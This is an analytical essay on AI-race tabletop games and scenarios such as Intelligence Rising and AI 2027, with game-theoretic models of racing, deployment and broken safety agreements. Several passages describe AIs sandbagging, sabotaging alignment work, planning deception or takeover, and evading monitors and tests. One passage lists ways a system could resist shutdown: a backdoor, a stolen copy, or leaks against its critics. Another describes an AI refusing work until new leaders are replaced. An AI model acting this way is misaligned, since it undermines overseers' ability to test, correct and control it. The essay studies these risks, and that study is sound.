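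The drawback is that a single draw affects the whole session. If the AI happens to have good goals, a reckless company may do no harm, and its players may conclude that recklessness was fine. Comparing careful and careless developers would take many sessions with the same goals, which could be arranged by choosing the goals in advance. In the introductory scenario of the game released in *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, the players act as the AI, whose job is to maximise a score based on expressions of human happiness. Everyone then knows what is wrong with the AI, so the game can't represent a developer's uncertainty about it.

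### Known odds and hidden dangers

The AI Launch Game, which its designer describes in the forum series *Press Your Luck*, is unusual in having published thresholds. Four to eight players run companies or academic groups, each with a program that can improve other programs. Each program has power and safety scores that start at 101, and companies also have a market score. Each turn, a player chooses one score to improve, multiplying it by the program's power and dividing by 100. The game ends when any program's power passes 10 billion and computers take over the world.

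One player then rolls a die and adds 3. If the total is higher than the exponent of the safety score (2 for a score in the hundreds, 3 for one in the thousands), everyone loses. A safety score below 10,000 therefore always ends in disaster, and a score of at least a billion never does. Between those scores, each tenfold increase lowers the chance of disaster by about 17 percentage points.

These rules encourage players to put off safety work. A player who chooses safety in the first turn raises it from 101 to 103. A player who first builds the program's power to 986 can then raise safety from 101 to 996 in one turn. The designer noticed that academic groups had no reason to invest in safety until just before power reached risky levels. The multiplication rule causes this late burst of safety work, which would occur even among players who cared a great deal about safety. The rule may still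 be reasonable, since some AI researchers hope to use advanced AI for safety research.

Once a program's power reaches 1,000, it may launch itself without permission. The chance each turn is one in six while its power is in the thousands and one in two when it is in the hundreds of thousands. A player who knows this can stop increasing power at 986 and work on safety without risking an accidental launch. Reaching a safety score of a billion from there takes eight turns, but a rival at the same level who keeps improving power ends the game in four.

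In the AI Launch Game, the risk starts before anyone chooses to launch, so a company can't avoid it by building a powerful program and keeping it in-house. In Intelligence Rising, teams make the safety roll when they deploy, so a team that holds back RTAI doesn't have to roll. A game meant to test companies' promises about how they handle models internally would need a rule closer to the AI Launch Game's.

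The same designer asks what would happen if an umpire secretly chose where the danger zone starts and safety research could help players find it. Players could no longer stop at 986 and feel secure. Early safety research would then be worth doing because it would help them decide when to stop, even if it did nothing to improve the final odds. Real developers are in roughly this position when they test a new model for dangerous abilities.

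One early free-form session of the role-play that became Intelligence Rising left the danger uncertain. Avin and colleagues report that the session ended in 2035, after several sources had told *The New York Times* that somebody had built AGI. The sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. In these games the facilitator kept some facts hidden until the debrief. Players who see a range like that have to decide whom to believe, but they don't when the facilitator announces the number they need to roll.

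Hidden difficulty also changes the chance that several deployed systems are all safe. The *p*^*n* formula assumes that systems fail independently, but real developers train their systems in similar ways. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these shared methods are equally likely to be sound or flawed. If they are sound, every system is safe, and if they are flawed, each has a 0.6 chance of being safe. Each system still has a 0.8 chance overall, but the chance that all three are safe is 0.608, compared with 0.512 when the rolls are independent. A bad test result at one company would also be a warning for the other two. When every team rolls separately, teams learn nothing from one another's results, so they have less reason to share such findings than real developers do.

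### When safety work also improves the product

All the calculations so far assume that safety slows development. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the 2013 model, one commenter suggested that teams might need their AI to be safe in at least some respects for it to be effective in the real world. For instance, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it easier both to control and to sell.

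The model can include this by letting each unit of safety reduce speed by only *k* units, with *k* below 1 because part of the work also makes the AI better. When no team knows any capability, the equilibrium safety level becomes *s* = μ/(*ken*). For the two bitter rivals with μ = 1, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the safety level they choose from 0.5 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues reached a related conclusion. Risk falls in their model when a team gains little by skipping precautions, and they suggested steering research towards technologies for which this is true.

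A tabletop game could represent profitable safety work as a safety technology that also adds one to the team's budget or talent. One reason not to give every safety technology this bonus is that customers reward only the safety they can see. A model that behaves well because it knows people are watching might sell well, and a company would earn little by spending months finding out how it behaves unobserved. If the game included both kinds of technology, players would probably do the profitable safety work without having promised to. The facilitator would therefore learn more about whether players keep their promises from what they did with the unprofitable kind.

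## What do players in the developer role usually do?

Company teams in Intelligence Rising mostly race. They also lobby governments about safety, put off their own safety research and spy on one another. This account is based on the pooled recollections of Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran the 43 games from 2020 to 2024. They published it with Alexander Saeri as a preprint in October 2024 and in the journal *Futures* in 2025.

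### How the facilitators pooled their observations

Avin facilitated 20 of the 43 games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, and ten games had more than one facilitator. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, with 20 to 60 players who hadn't met before. Existing groups arranged the other 38. University courses and think tanks or other non-profits arranged seven each, student groups and non-academic training courses six each, AI companies four, and academic groups, insurers and others the remaining eight. The findings cover all these groups together.

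The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, recording the date, place and type of group, any changes to the rules, and the main events in the early, middle, late and final stages. Facilitators also ranked how strongly 11 themes had featured, including espionage, military threats, agreements and competition for research talent. They completed 17 forms, which cover 40 per cent of the games, and wrote reports for clients on about a quarter of the games. At least 15 or so games therefore have neither a form nor a report.

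Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each of the other three a refresher document based only on that person's own forms. The three then agreed on a set of questions, including one about recurring storylines, strategies and player behaviours, and each listed answers alone. In a joint session led by Saeri, they put the answers on a virtual whiteboard, grouped similar ones and labelled each group. This produced 12 clusters of recurring behaviour and events, with examples.

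Writing the lists separately made it harder for one person's opinion to sway the others at that stage. However, the three had been exchanging lessons for years and had run some games together, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. Facilitators may also be more likely to remember a company that stole its rival's AI in the final minutes than one that quietly did its safety research. The published clusters don't show how many of the three listed each behaviour or which session each example came from. The facilitators' uses of "most games" and "often" are shared impressions that nobody outside the team can convert into percentages.

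### Racing and recruiting

When all research is public, the technology companies almost always race each other. They use their policy actions to recruit researchers or poach them from competitors, choose research projects that will bring in more talent, and compete to be first with each promising advance.

The facilitators don't explain why public research has this effect, but the rules suggest a reason. Once a company publishes a breakthrough, its rivals can build on it, so the company has to find the next one to regain its lead. Public research also lets every player see who is close behind. In the mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams also take more risks when they can see one another's capabilities than when they don't know any team's, including their own.

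Players also concentrate on gathering AI talent. Tencent, for instance, creates university scholarships. Under the dice rules described earlier, a project that needs three successes has a 32 per cent chance with six units of talent and a 43 per cent chance with seven, so one successful recruitment drive helps a lot. Talent is just as useful to a company that wants to do more safety research, so gathering it is weak evidence of how much a team cares about safety. How the team uses the talent is better evidence.

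The designers based the talent rule on what they saw in 2019, when DeepMind's concentration of researchers led to breakthroughs that attracted more researchers. They acknowledge that the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic has since weakened the idea that one leader takes everything, but they think top researchers still prefer to join the labs making the most exciting advances.

Computing power causes conflict in most games, and the designers added a separate rule for it at one participant's request. In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan. Those actions ended with the Chinese military seizing the factories of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and American companies then had far fewer chips. Such disruptions tend to slow AI progress without stopping it, and they increase instability and mistrust. A company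 team that hoped a chip shortage would give it time to work on safety would probably still be in a race, though a slower one, and the world would be more dangerous.

Companies also bargain for resources. Tension often arises when the American government asks a company to develop autonomous weapons, because the company has more research capacity. The company team discusses the request and sometimes refuses. In quite a few games, it agrees in exchange for resources "or favorable policy", a phrase that appears in the preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues but not in the journal version. No other example in the clusters mentions a company team debating a decision among themselves, so the study provides little evidence about how two or three people playing one company's leaders reach a choice.

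### Getting someone else to pay for safety

Company players spend a fair amount of time persuading governments, both their own and the rival country's, that AI and AI safety matter. Most of this happens while the teams negotiate, before they choose their moves, and talking doesn't use up either of a company's two policy actions. Some companies also assign talent to safety projects, sometimes in coordination with another company, or set up a safety research organisation with a government.

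As RTAI comes within reach, companies trying to build it either ignore safety until the very end or try to get governments to invest in safety. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, companies put most of their talent, openly or in secret, into basic research that unlocks the next level of AI. When they get close to RTAI, they rush to move talent to the safety technologies they have skipped and urge others to do the same, while preparing to deploy. The facilitators call it hypocritical for companies to warn everyone about the danger and then cut corners. In the executive summary of the 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that companies stress safety to governments but often give it a low priority internally. The journal version has no executive summary, but its examples support the same description.

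The warnings may still be sincere. In the earlier example with invented safety odds, Alphabet was most likely to win when a rival did the safety research and shared it. Government-funded safety research helps a company in much the same way, since the company's own talent can stay on the breakthrough. A selfish player would therefore ask governments to pay, but so would a frightened player who thinks the company must not fall behind. The facilitator sees every team's research, including the secret projects, and could compare what each company said about safety with the talent it assigned to safety research. The study doesn't include that comparison or establish how often the company that lobbied hardest for safety was the one that neglected it.

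Some players may leave safety late because they recognise the danger late. In the first couple of turns, especially in games played before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. Their attention usually shifted to catastrophic risks later in the game. If late recognition were the main cause, better-informed players should start safety research sooner. The facilitators found that players knew more about AI risk as the years passed. They report that this focused the games on the harder problems of racing and coordination, but they don't mention companies starting safety work earlier. They concluded that information and lobbying would not be enough to change companies' behaviour without different incentives.

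Because each turn covers two years, a company that starts its safety research as late as the final turn may still have up to two years of game time to do it. The result therefore shows that players put safety after capabilities, but not how many months a real company would leave for it.

### Secrets, theft and sabotage

In most games, most teams use underhand tactics in private while appearing honest in public and criticising others for unethical behaviour. Companies do secret research, sometimes in breach of an agreement, and spy on their rivals. Hacking is also common among companies, though governments do more of it.

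In one example, Tencent has a secret project to develop and deploy RTAI, and the American government attacks it in a cyber operation with Microsoft's help. Tencent's success then depends on its cyber defences as well as its research. Theft of this kind is among the most common events in the games. Players steal algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system and let whoever has them run it. The victims often don't find out until late in the game that a rival has the technology they spent hours developing.

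According to the facilitators, it is surprisingly common for one side to lead in AI research late in the game while the other leads in cyber power. In quite a few games, the side that is behind launches an attack to stop the leader from reaching RTAI. For example, China and Tencent together try to halt Alphabet's project, or to put themselves in a position to steal the technology. The leading company may pool its defences with its allies, but these can still fail on a dice roll. In the laboratory race experiment described earlier, falling behind also led participants to make unsafe choices, although they could only take risks with their own development and could not attack the leader.

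In these games, American companies hide actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies break commitments to theirs. Players on a Chinese company's team tend to plan their moves with the Chinese government team without being told to. Since most players came from Europe and North America, this may partly reflect how they imagine Chinese companies work.

The rules make deception easy, and the facilitators expect it in a zero-sum game. Companies can demand inspections of their rivals, but teams rarely prioritize audits of AI laboratories. An audit might protect everyone, but the team that arranges it has to use one of its own two actions. Teams therefore tend to leave audits, like safety research, for somebody else to do, even when they expect rivals to hide research.

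### Several teams finishing together

Often, more than one team develops RTAI in the final turn. The facilitators call this pattern "winners take all rather than winner takes all". In their example, a basic research breakthrough becomes public, either because a team made it or the facilitator introduced it as an independent discovery. Several companies then commit much of their talent to building and deploying the system.

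Theft can also leave both sides able to deploy, if one steals the other's research while the facilitator is resolving the final turn. This leads sometimes to negotiations and sometimes to attacks. In other games nobody responds, and both sides roll for safety.

Two-year turns and announced outside discoveries make ties likely, so the number of ties in these games is poor evidence that real companies will finish together. When players learn that rivals have the same breakthrough, they rush to use it and never delay for safety reasons. This behavior depends less on the turn length and announcements.

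Players often objected to scenarios in which one company became rich enough to control the future. The game's rules allow a company to win through its budget alone, so the objections came from the players' own beliefs. The facilitators think the players may have been realistic about markets, or may have found it hard to imagine something so unfamiliar. They cite the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s as a precedent.

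### The team that argues for safety

In almost every game, at least one team champions AI safety, sometimes starting midway through, perhaps because its players have begun to recognise the risks. The facilitators found that such a team is often crucial to steering the game towards safer deployment, but a good ending is still far from certain.

They also doubt that the team always means it. Its players may be expressing their personal views or cynically trying to gain soft power. One way to tell would be to check how the team uses its talent. A team that publicly calls for caution while secretly putting all its researchers on the next breakthrough is probably after soft power. A team that privately assigns talent to safety gains no reputation from it, so it is more likely to be sincere.

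Acting on personal conviction would not make players' behaviour unrealistic, since real AI companies also employ people who worry about safety. But on a team of two or three, one such player makes up a large share of the company's leadership, while the same person at a real company with thousands of staff might have no say in what it deploys.

The strong advocate for safety in a game may not be a company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this advocate an "actor", a term that also covers the government teams, and they observe that players representing China's government tend to make aligned AI a priority. They also report that players generally portray AI companies as more irresponsible than the American or Chinese government, especially near the end of the game. A game can therefore have both a strong advocate for safety and companies that neglect it.

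### Which behaviours appear in other games

Public accounts of other games contain much less about what company players chose to do. They give more detail about the events and rules surrounding those choices.

| Behaviour | Intelligence Rising | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between companies | Almost always, when all research is public | Built into the start of the AI Futures exercise and into Contrary Research's team briefing |
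| Urging governments to take safety seriously | A fair amount of company players' time | No clear public example |
| Leaving safety research late | Usual among companies trying to reach RTAI | Rewarded by the rules of the AI Launch Game |
| Gathering talent and computing power | A major focus for players | Nothing to gather in The Endgame |
| Theft or cyberattack | Among the most common events | Cyberattacks in every AI Futures session |
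| Several teams reaching the most advanced AI together | Often | No clear public example |

Cyber operations have the strongest support of any behaviour across exercises with different designs. However, the AI Futures exercise begins after China has stolen an AI, and the published description doesn't attribute later attacks to companies. The exercise is therefore evidence that a leading company is likely to be a target, but not that companies will steal from one another.

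Players seem to gather talent only when a game has rules for it, and The Endgame had none. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes that a successor include chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. If it does, company players will probably compete for those too. It also proposes that each new model earn money for its developer but carry some chance of being dangerous. Companies would then have to weigh safety against profit with every model, and a facilitator could see long before the final turn whether they were postponing safety work.

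Companies try to influence governments in both The Endgame and Intelligence Rising. As an example of what motivated players, The Endgame's designer mentions xAI wanting to install "AI czars" in government. That is an attempt to gain power, whereas the lobbying in Intelligence Rising is at least partly about safety.

It would be especially useful to know whether company players race when they have no prize to win. In the AI Futures session that Adler describes, players pursued their characters' goals, but he also hoped their combined choices would end the simulation peacefully. If company players there raced as hard as those in Intelligence Rising, the wish to win the game would be a less likely explanation for the racing. The AI Futures Project has not published how often they raced.

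## Do developer players delay when safety is in doubt?

No team in Intelligence Rising held back RTAI over safety concerns when the time came to deploy it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues highlight this because facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to hold back in almost all the games, and many players already knew the arguments about AI risk. The claim is worded identically in their 2024 preprint and the journal version.

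In the study, no team on the point of deploying delayed over "imminent safety concerns". Teams may still have stopped research earlier in the game, or delayed deployment for other reasons, such as to get a better deal with a rival. The finding covers government teams as well as companies, although when the American government and a company form a partnership in these games, the company often keeps the final decision about deployment. The study doesn't give the number of games that reached a deployment decision, and a few ended earlier because one side had gained an overwhelming advantage, so the finding can't be turned into a rate.

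### Stopping early and stopping late

Players sometimes paused AI development before anyone reached AGI or CAIS. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often prevented a catastrophe because it left time to verify that the technology was safe, though they add that such caution is "perhaps less realistic".

Both findings can hold because the two decisions come at different points in the game. A team that pauses early has no finished system to give up. It can move its talent to safety projects or products, and it has turns left to bargain with the others and see whether they stop too. A team that delays at the end already has RTAI, or is one roll away from it, after working toward it all session, and its rivals may be about to deploy theirs.

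The study doesn't report how many early pauses there were or whether they were joint. A company could hardly have prevented a catastrophe by pausing alone. If Alphabet stops and Tencent carries on, Tencent still reaches RTAI and rolls for safety. A pause that worked must have held back every team near the top of the technology tree, whether by agreement, by government order or because nobody else was close.

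The rules also make early pauses look good. If nobody deploys RTAI, no safety roll can fail, and the session ends after a few hours without showing whether the pause would have lasted another 20 years. Players who managed to pause may also have been more cooperative from the start, in which case their games might have gone better anyway.

Some teams tried to arrange joint restraint in the closing stages. Facilitators saw this more often when players portrayed American and Chinese leaders realistically, but under time pressure the two states usually failed to find terms that suited both. A company considering a delay at that point had little reason to expect others to delay too. Real developers also distinguish between stopping alone and stopping together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for a globally coordinated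 pause mechanism in June 2026.

### Three kinds of warning

Whether a refusal to delay looks reckless also depends on what the company knew. It may have known only that it had skipped safety research, so its system could be fine but nobody had done the work to show it. It may have seen ambiguous signs of misalignment, such as odd behaviour that could be deception or a harmless quirk. Or it may have had clear proof, such as a plan to sabotage the company that investigators had traced to the AI and reproduced.

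Conditional safety commitments are easiest to apply when there is clear proof of danger, because everyone can see that the condition has been met. Missing research can also trigger a commitment if the commitment specifies which research must come first. Ambiguous signs are harder because someone has to decide whether they meet the condition, and that person often runs the company that a pause would hurt.

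In Intelligence Rising, missing safety research was the teams' only reason to doubt that RTAI was safe, since the published rules include no test of it before deployment. The finding that teams did not delay therefore suggests that players will tolerate a known gap in safety work, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if they caught their AI lying.

In exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran in Europe, officials had no agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They were playing governments, so this is only indirect evidence about companies. A company's leaders would have the same trouble with a vaguely worded safety promise, and they would also have a motive to keep arguing, since the system stays in use while they do.

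### The choice in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* makes an ambiguous warning the turning point of its story. In September 2027, OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it and has put it in charge of cybersecurity. An older, weaker system, Agent-3, helps monitor it.

Two things then worry the safety team. Copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to them, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to spoil the work. Probes, tools that look for telltale patterns inside the network, also suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks, but the probes are known to raise false alarms. Earlier experiments with deliberately misaligned models had shown that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove scheming. That is a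 reason to distrust a clean test result, but it doesn't show that Agent-4 is scheming.

AI Futures Project has the safety team argue that the anomalies might each be innocent but form a troubling pattern together. Some invented numbers show why this reasoning can be sound. Suppose the team starts out thinking that Agent-4 is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that a certain alarm goes off for 90 per cent of misaligned systems and 40 per cent of aligned ones. One alarm raises the chance of misalignment from 50 to 69 per cent:

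0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69

A second, independent alarm of the same quality raises the probability that the system is unsafe to 84 per cent, which still leaves about a one-in-six chance that the company would be shelving a safe system. If both alarms had the same cause, such as a quirk of the training method, the second would raise the probability much less.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3, and use it to design a system that is easier to understand, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is two months behind. A whistleblower then leaks the team's memo to *The New York Times*. The American government responds by creating an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and both camps present their case to it.

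OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed. Such a compromise makes it hard to record whether developers keep their promises, because OpenBrain would have responded to the warning, and could say so in public, with hardly any delay. A facilitator who notes only whether the company "took action" would count this as caution.

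The leaders may also have exaggerated how far the safety team's plan would set OpenBrain back. In August, before Agent-4, OpenBrain's systems were speeding up its algorithmic research 25-fold, compared with 10-fold at DeepCent. OpenBrain would therefore still have made progress if it had gone back to Agent-3. But it would have had to use some of that speedup to investigate Agent-4 while DeepCent kept improving.

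The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues. In the other, the company slows down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) summarises this second ending as OpenBrain learning that Agent-4 is misaligned and shutting it down. The clear proof comes after the branch point, so a company that refuses to slow down until it has proof might never get it. The 2026 scenario gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only one month behind, which would make even a short investigation a greater threat to its lead.

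AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible. It then went back to the same branch point and wrote the slowdown ending to show what it thought was the most likely way for humans to stay in control. The group considers slowing down the better choice, although it doesn't endorse everything that follows. It says the tabletop exercises forced its writers to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI and gave them a better sense of the strategic landscape. No published count shows how often players chose to slow down, and having two endings doesn't mean they did so half the time.

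In an online discussion, a reader asked why Agent-4 doesn't resist when the committee cuts off the memory that its copies share. It runs the company's cybersecurity, so it could have planted a backdoor, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or leaked damaging stories about the staff who wanted it shut down. One of the writers called this the best objection so far and replied that none of this had happened in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. If so, the games may make slowing down look easier than it would be.

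### What players report from the exercises

Players of the AI Futures exercise have described some sessions in online discussions, and several of these accounts include a slowdown or a warning. The accounts are short and informal, and unusual sessions are probably overrepresented because they make better stories.

The account of the session with the suspected AI is second-hand. Whenever the Western players tried to find out what their AI could do, it declared that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The other players were horrified and assumed that it was misaligned. In fact the AI had been given good goals, and its player explained afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition to a world with AGI. The account doesn't include how the leading company responded.

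The warning was ambiguous and turned out to be a false alarm about the AI's goals. The behaviour was still serious for the company, because an AI that hides its abilities makes every safety test unreliable, whatever its motives. A promise to pause when tests can no longer measure an AI's abilities would have applied here, but a promise to pause when an AI is "misaligned" might not have.

In another session, the American government had taken over the leading company, and the AI refused to do any more work on advancing AI until people it trusted were put in charge. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress. The participant who described this thought the session unrealistic, partly because it began with an optimistic mix of goals for the AI. The AI's open refusal was a very clear warning, but it proved only that the AI would disobey new leaders it did not trust.

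One of the organisers recalled an exercise in which every AI was misaligned, and the AIs all declined to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't expect to control the superintelligences that would result. The safety team in *AI 2027* asks its company to hold back in the same way. In both of these sessions, development slowed because the AI wouldn't continue, and neither account attributes the decision to the company's leaders.

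Another player compared two versions of the exercise. The first resembled Plan A, a later proposal from the AI Futures Project. In Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. For this version, the organisers made the US administration much more worried about AI, and more competent, than they expect the real one to be. The administration led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second version, China was worried and competent, the American developers behaved as the players thought they would in reality, and the AIs won easily.

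In the second version, the American developers tested their AI, which wanted power but observed some ethical limits. Their tests were mainly designed to detect flagrant misconduct, which this AI wouldn't have committed, so they found nothing. No conditional commitment could have helped, because the danger sign that would have triggered it never appeared. In the first version, the pause followed from the outlook the organisers had given the American government. The session is therefore useful for exploring what a pause might achieve, but it isn't evidence that anyone would choose one.

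None of these accounts describes a company's leaders deciding on their own to shelve their best system because of a warning. This fits the finding from Intelligence Rising, but there are far too few accounts to confirm it.

### Why nobody waited

One explanation for the no-delay finding is the game's victory conditions, under which a team that holds back while others succeed has lost. The earlier invented odds show how strong this incentive is. Suppose *n* teams are ready to deploy, each system has a probability *p* of being safe, and any team that deploys shares in a safe outcome, which it values at 1. A team that holds back for good values a safe outcome at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the team deploys, its expected value is *p*^*n*. If it holds back, one roll fewer is needed and its expected value is *p*^(*n* − 1) × (1 − *e*). Holding back is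 better only when:

1 − *e* > *p*, or *e* < 1 − *p*

With *p* = 0.8, a team should hold back only if its enmity is below 0.2, meaning it considers its rivals' success more than 80 per cent as good as its own. A player who cares only about winning has an enmity of 1 and should never hold back, however bad the odds. Yet with three teams, one team's restraint would raise the chance of a safe ending from 51 to 64 per cent. The rules therefore reward that player for making a safe ending less likely.

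Players may also feel that their own caution is pointless when everybody shares the risk and their rivals are going to deploy anyway. But the shared risk can't by itself justify deploying in this example. More rivals make a safe ending less likely, which reduces the value of deploying and the value of holding back by the same proportion, so the number of teams cancels out of the formula. The shared risk might still affect how players feel, since a 13-point improvement in the odds is easier to care about than a 2-point one.

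A visible rival changes the calculation more. Suppose Alphabet is the only team that can deploy this turn. It can deploy now with a 0.8 chance of being safe, or wait a turn and raise the chance to 0.9. If it waits, a rival catches up with probability *q* and deploys a system that has a 0.8 chance of being safe. Alphabet's chance of winning after waiting is then:

0.9 × (1 − *q*) + 0.9 × 0.8 × *q* = 0.9 − 0.18*q*

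This is better than 0.8 as long as *q*, the rival's chance of catching up, is below about 0.56, so below that point even a player who cares only about winning should wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of countries developing superintelligence, similarly finds that a frontrunner chooses to pause if it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. When two states are almost level, however, racing is the only stable outcome, although both would prefer a mutual pause.

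If teams deployed only because of pressure from rivals, some with a comfortable lead would have waited. None did, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how often the deploying team had a clear lead. Leaders may also have had good reason to doubt that a lead would last, since a longer delay for safety work gives enemies more time to attack. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety efforts fail because a state that was behind started a conflict, fearing that its adversary's values would be locked in for good.

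Tiredness is another possible explanation. The decision comes after about four hours of play, and one participant said the AI Futures exercise lasted more than six. Tired people tend to stick to their plans, and the deploying team has planned to deploy. But some evidence suggests tiredness isn't the main cause. Eight of the 43 games were entirely remote. The facilitators found players more engaged in person than online, where email distracted them, but noticed no direct effect on how the stories developed. If tiredness or inattention explained the result, the more engaged sessions should have produced at least an occasional delay.

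The approaching end of the session probably matters more. Players who know that no further turn is coming have no future in the game to protect. The roll is also the climax of the session, and a team that delays denies everybody the chance to see what happens. More importantly, the study doesn't report whether a team that accepted the facilitator's offer would have had another turn to do the missing research. If not, delaying could not have made its system any safer, whereas a real company that postpones a release gets extra months to work on safety.

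Facilitators could separate these explanations by saving the position just before deployment and giving it to several new, rested groups on another day. Some groups would start tied and others with a clear lead. Some would be told that this was the last turn, and others only that play might continue. In half the sessions, a safe ending would count as a win for everyone. A last group could receive the same position plus a test result showing that the system had deceived its developers.

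## Do safety agreements between rival players hold?

A developer unwilling to hold back alone might hold back if its rivals did too. Players in Intelligence Rising make many kinds of agreement, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall only a few games with an agreement to slow down RTAI or develop it jointly. In those games, it was common for a player to break the agreement while others kept it.

### What players promise one another

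Most agreements commit teams to less than a slowdown, such as sharing research findings, coordinating safety projects or pooling cyber defences. Around the middle of the game, teams tend to set up joint organisations, such as an American industry body for AI safety. Some of these organisations have little to do with restraint. The American government team often spends its early turns persuading the American companies to join forces. This may lead to a partnership to build stronger AI, which Tencent's players could reasonably see as a reason to hurry.

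Joining a safety project is fairly low-risk. If Tencent promises to help and then sends nobody, Alphabet loses some help but keeps its own findings. A treaty to slow down is much riskier, because Alphabet falls further behind each turn that it complies while Tencent cheats. The agreements that could reduce the danger most are therefore the riskiest for players to sign.

In one of the facilitators' examples, Microsoft signs a treaty not to push the frontier of AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then secretly pushes it anyway. Its promise resembles the conditional safety commitments that real developers publish, except that other parties have signed it too. Their signatures may have made cheating more attractive, because the other teams slow down for as long as they believe in the treaty, while Microsoft does not.

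Other agreements end openly, often when an election replaces a Democratic American president with a Republican and the government team abandons its earlier strategy and the agreements that went with it. The damage depends on how the players portray the new president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players had trouble switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's, so these broken agreements may partly reflect players' assumptions about a party they don't support.

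### The defection check

Some facilitators handle secret breaches with an optional rule called the defection check. It typically comes after the United States and China have led the negotiation of a treaty, with the companies' support. The facilitator privately asks each party whether it will comply or try to defect, and tells it how easy defection would be. Defection becomes harder as the parties put more effort into verification.

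Usually at least one team with a lot of AI talent tries to cheat on the agreement. The likely reason is that the rules let such a team hide three units in a secret project and still appear busy with permitted work. Under the earlier dice rules, three units have a 70 per cent chance of a breakthrough that needs one success. A team that can hide only one unit has a 33 per cent chance, so it has less to gain from the same risk.

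However, when a treaty has four parties, at least one may well cheat even if most players keep their word. If each party independently complied 80 per cent of the time, at least one would cheat in 59 per cent of treaties (1 − 0.8⁴). The study doesn't report how many checks the facilitators ran or how many parties defected in each, so we can't infer from it how trustworthy a typical company player is.

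The check may also encourage cheating, because the facilitator tells players who had meant to comply that they could defect and how hard it would be. Without the rule, they would have to think of defecting themselves, but the leaders of a real company with a great deal at stake would probably do so.

Breaking an agreement can do more harm than failing to reach one. When teams rush to draft an agreement near the end of a game, defections often lead to cyberattacks or military conflict in the final minutes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add in their preprint that trust is difficult and deception is common even with agreements in place.

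### Why the last turn is dangerous

A small repeated game with invented payoffs helps explain the late defections. In the game, Alphabet and Tencent have promised to hold back, and each decides every turn whether to keep its promise.

| | Tencent keeps its promise | Tencent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet keeps its promise | Each gets 3 | Alphabet gets 0, Tencent gets 5 |
| Alphabet cheats | Alphabet gets 5, Tencent gets 0 | Each gets 1 |

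If they play only once, cheating pays whatever the rival does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Over many turns, each company can punish the other. Suppose both keep their promises until one cheats, after which both cheat for good. Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next turn compared with this one, so that when δ is 0.5, a point next turn is worth half a point now. Keeping the promise is then worth:

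3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Cheating now brings 5 points this turn and 1 point in every later turn:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the promise is at least as good for a company as cheating when δ, the weight it gives to future payoffs, is 0.5 or more. A company with a lower δ will cheat, and if its rival knows this, the agreement fails at once.

If players know which turn is the last, they have no incentive to keep a safety agreement, however patient the companies are. Nobody can punish cheating in the last turn, so both companies cheat. Keeping the agreement in the turn before therefore earns no reward, and the same reasoning runs back to the first turn. Players don't have to reason that far for the agreement to break, because they only have to notice that the session is nearly over.

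The calculation also assumes that cheating is always detected before the next turn. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* each turn, the weight players must put on the future for the agreement to hold rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + *d*). This is 0.67 when inspectors catch half the cheats and 0.8 when they catch a quarter. In Intelligence Rising, where victims of theft often learn of it only late in the game, *d* may be low unless the teams have spent resources on verification.

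Better inspection doesn't deter cheating in the last turn unless a penalty follows immediately. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* and the penalty is *P* points, cheating is worth 5 − *dP* on average, compared with 3 for keeping the promise, so *dP* has to be more than 2 to deter it. If inspectors catch half the cheats, the penalty has to be more than 4 points, which is larger than the 3 points for a turn of cooperation. Rival companies may be unable to impose a penalty that large. Governments might be able to, by fining a company or cutting off its chips.

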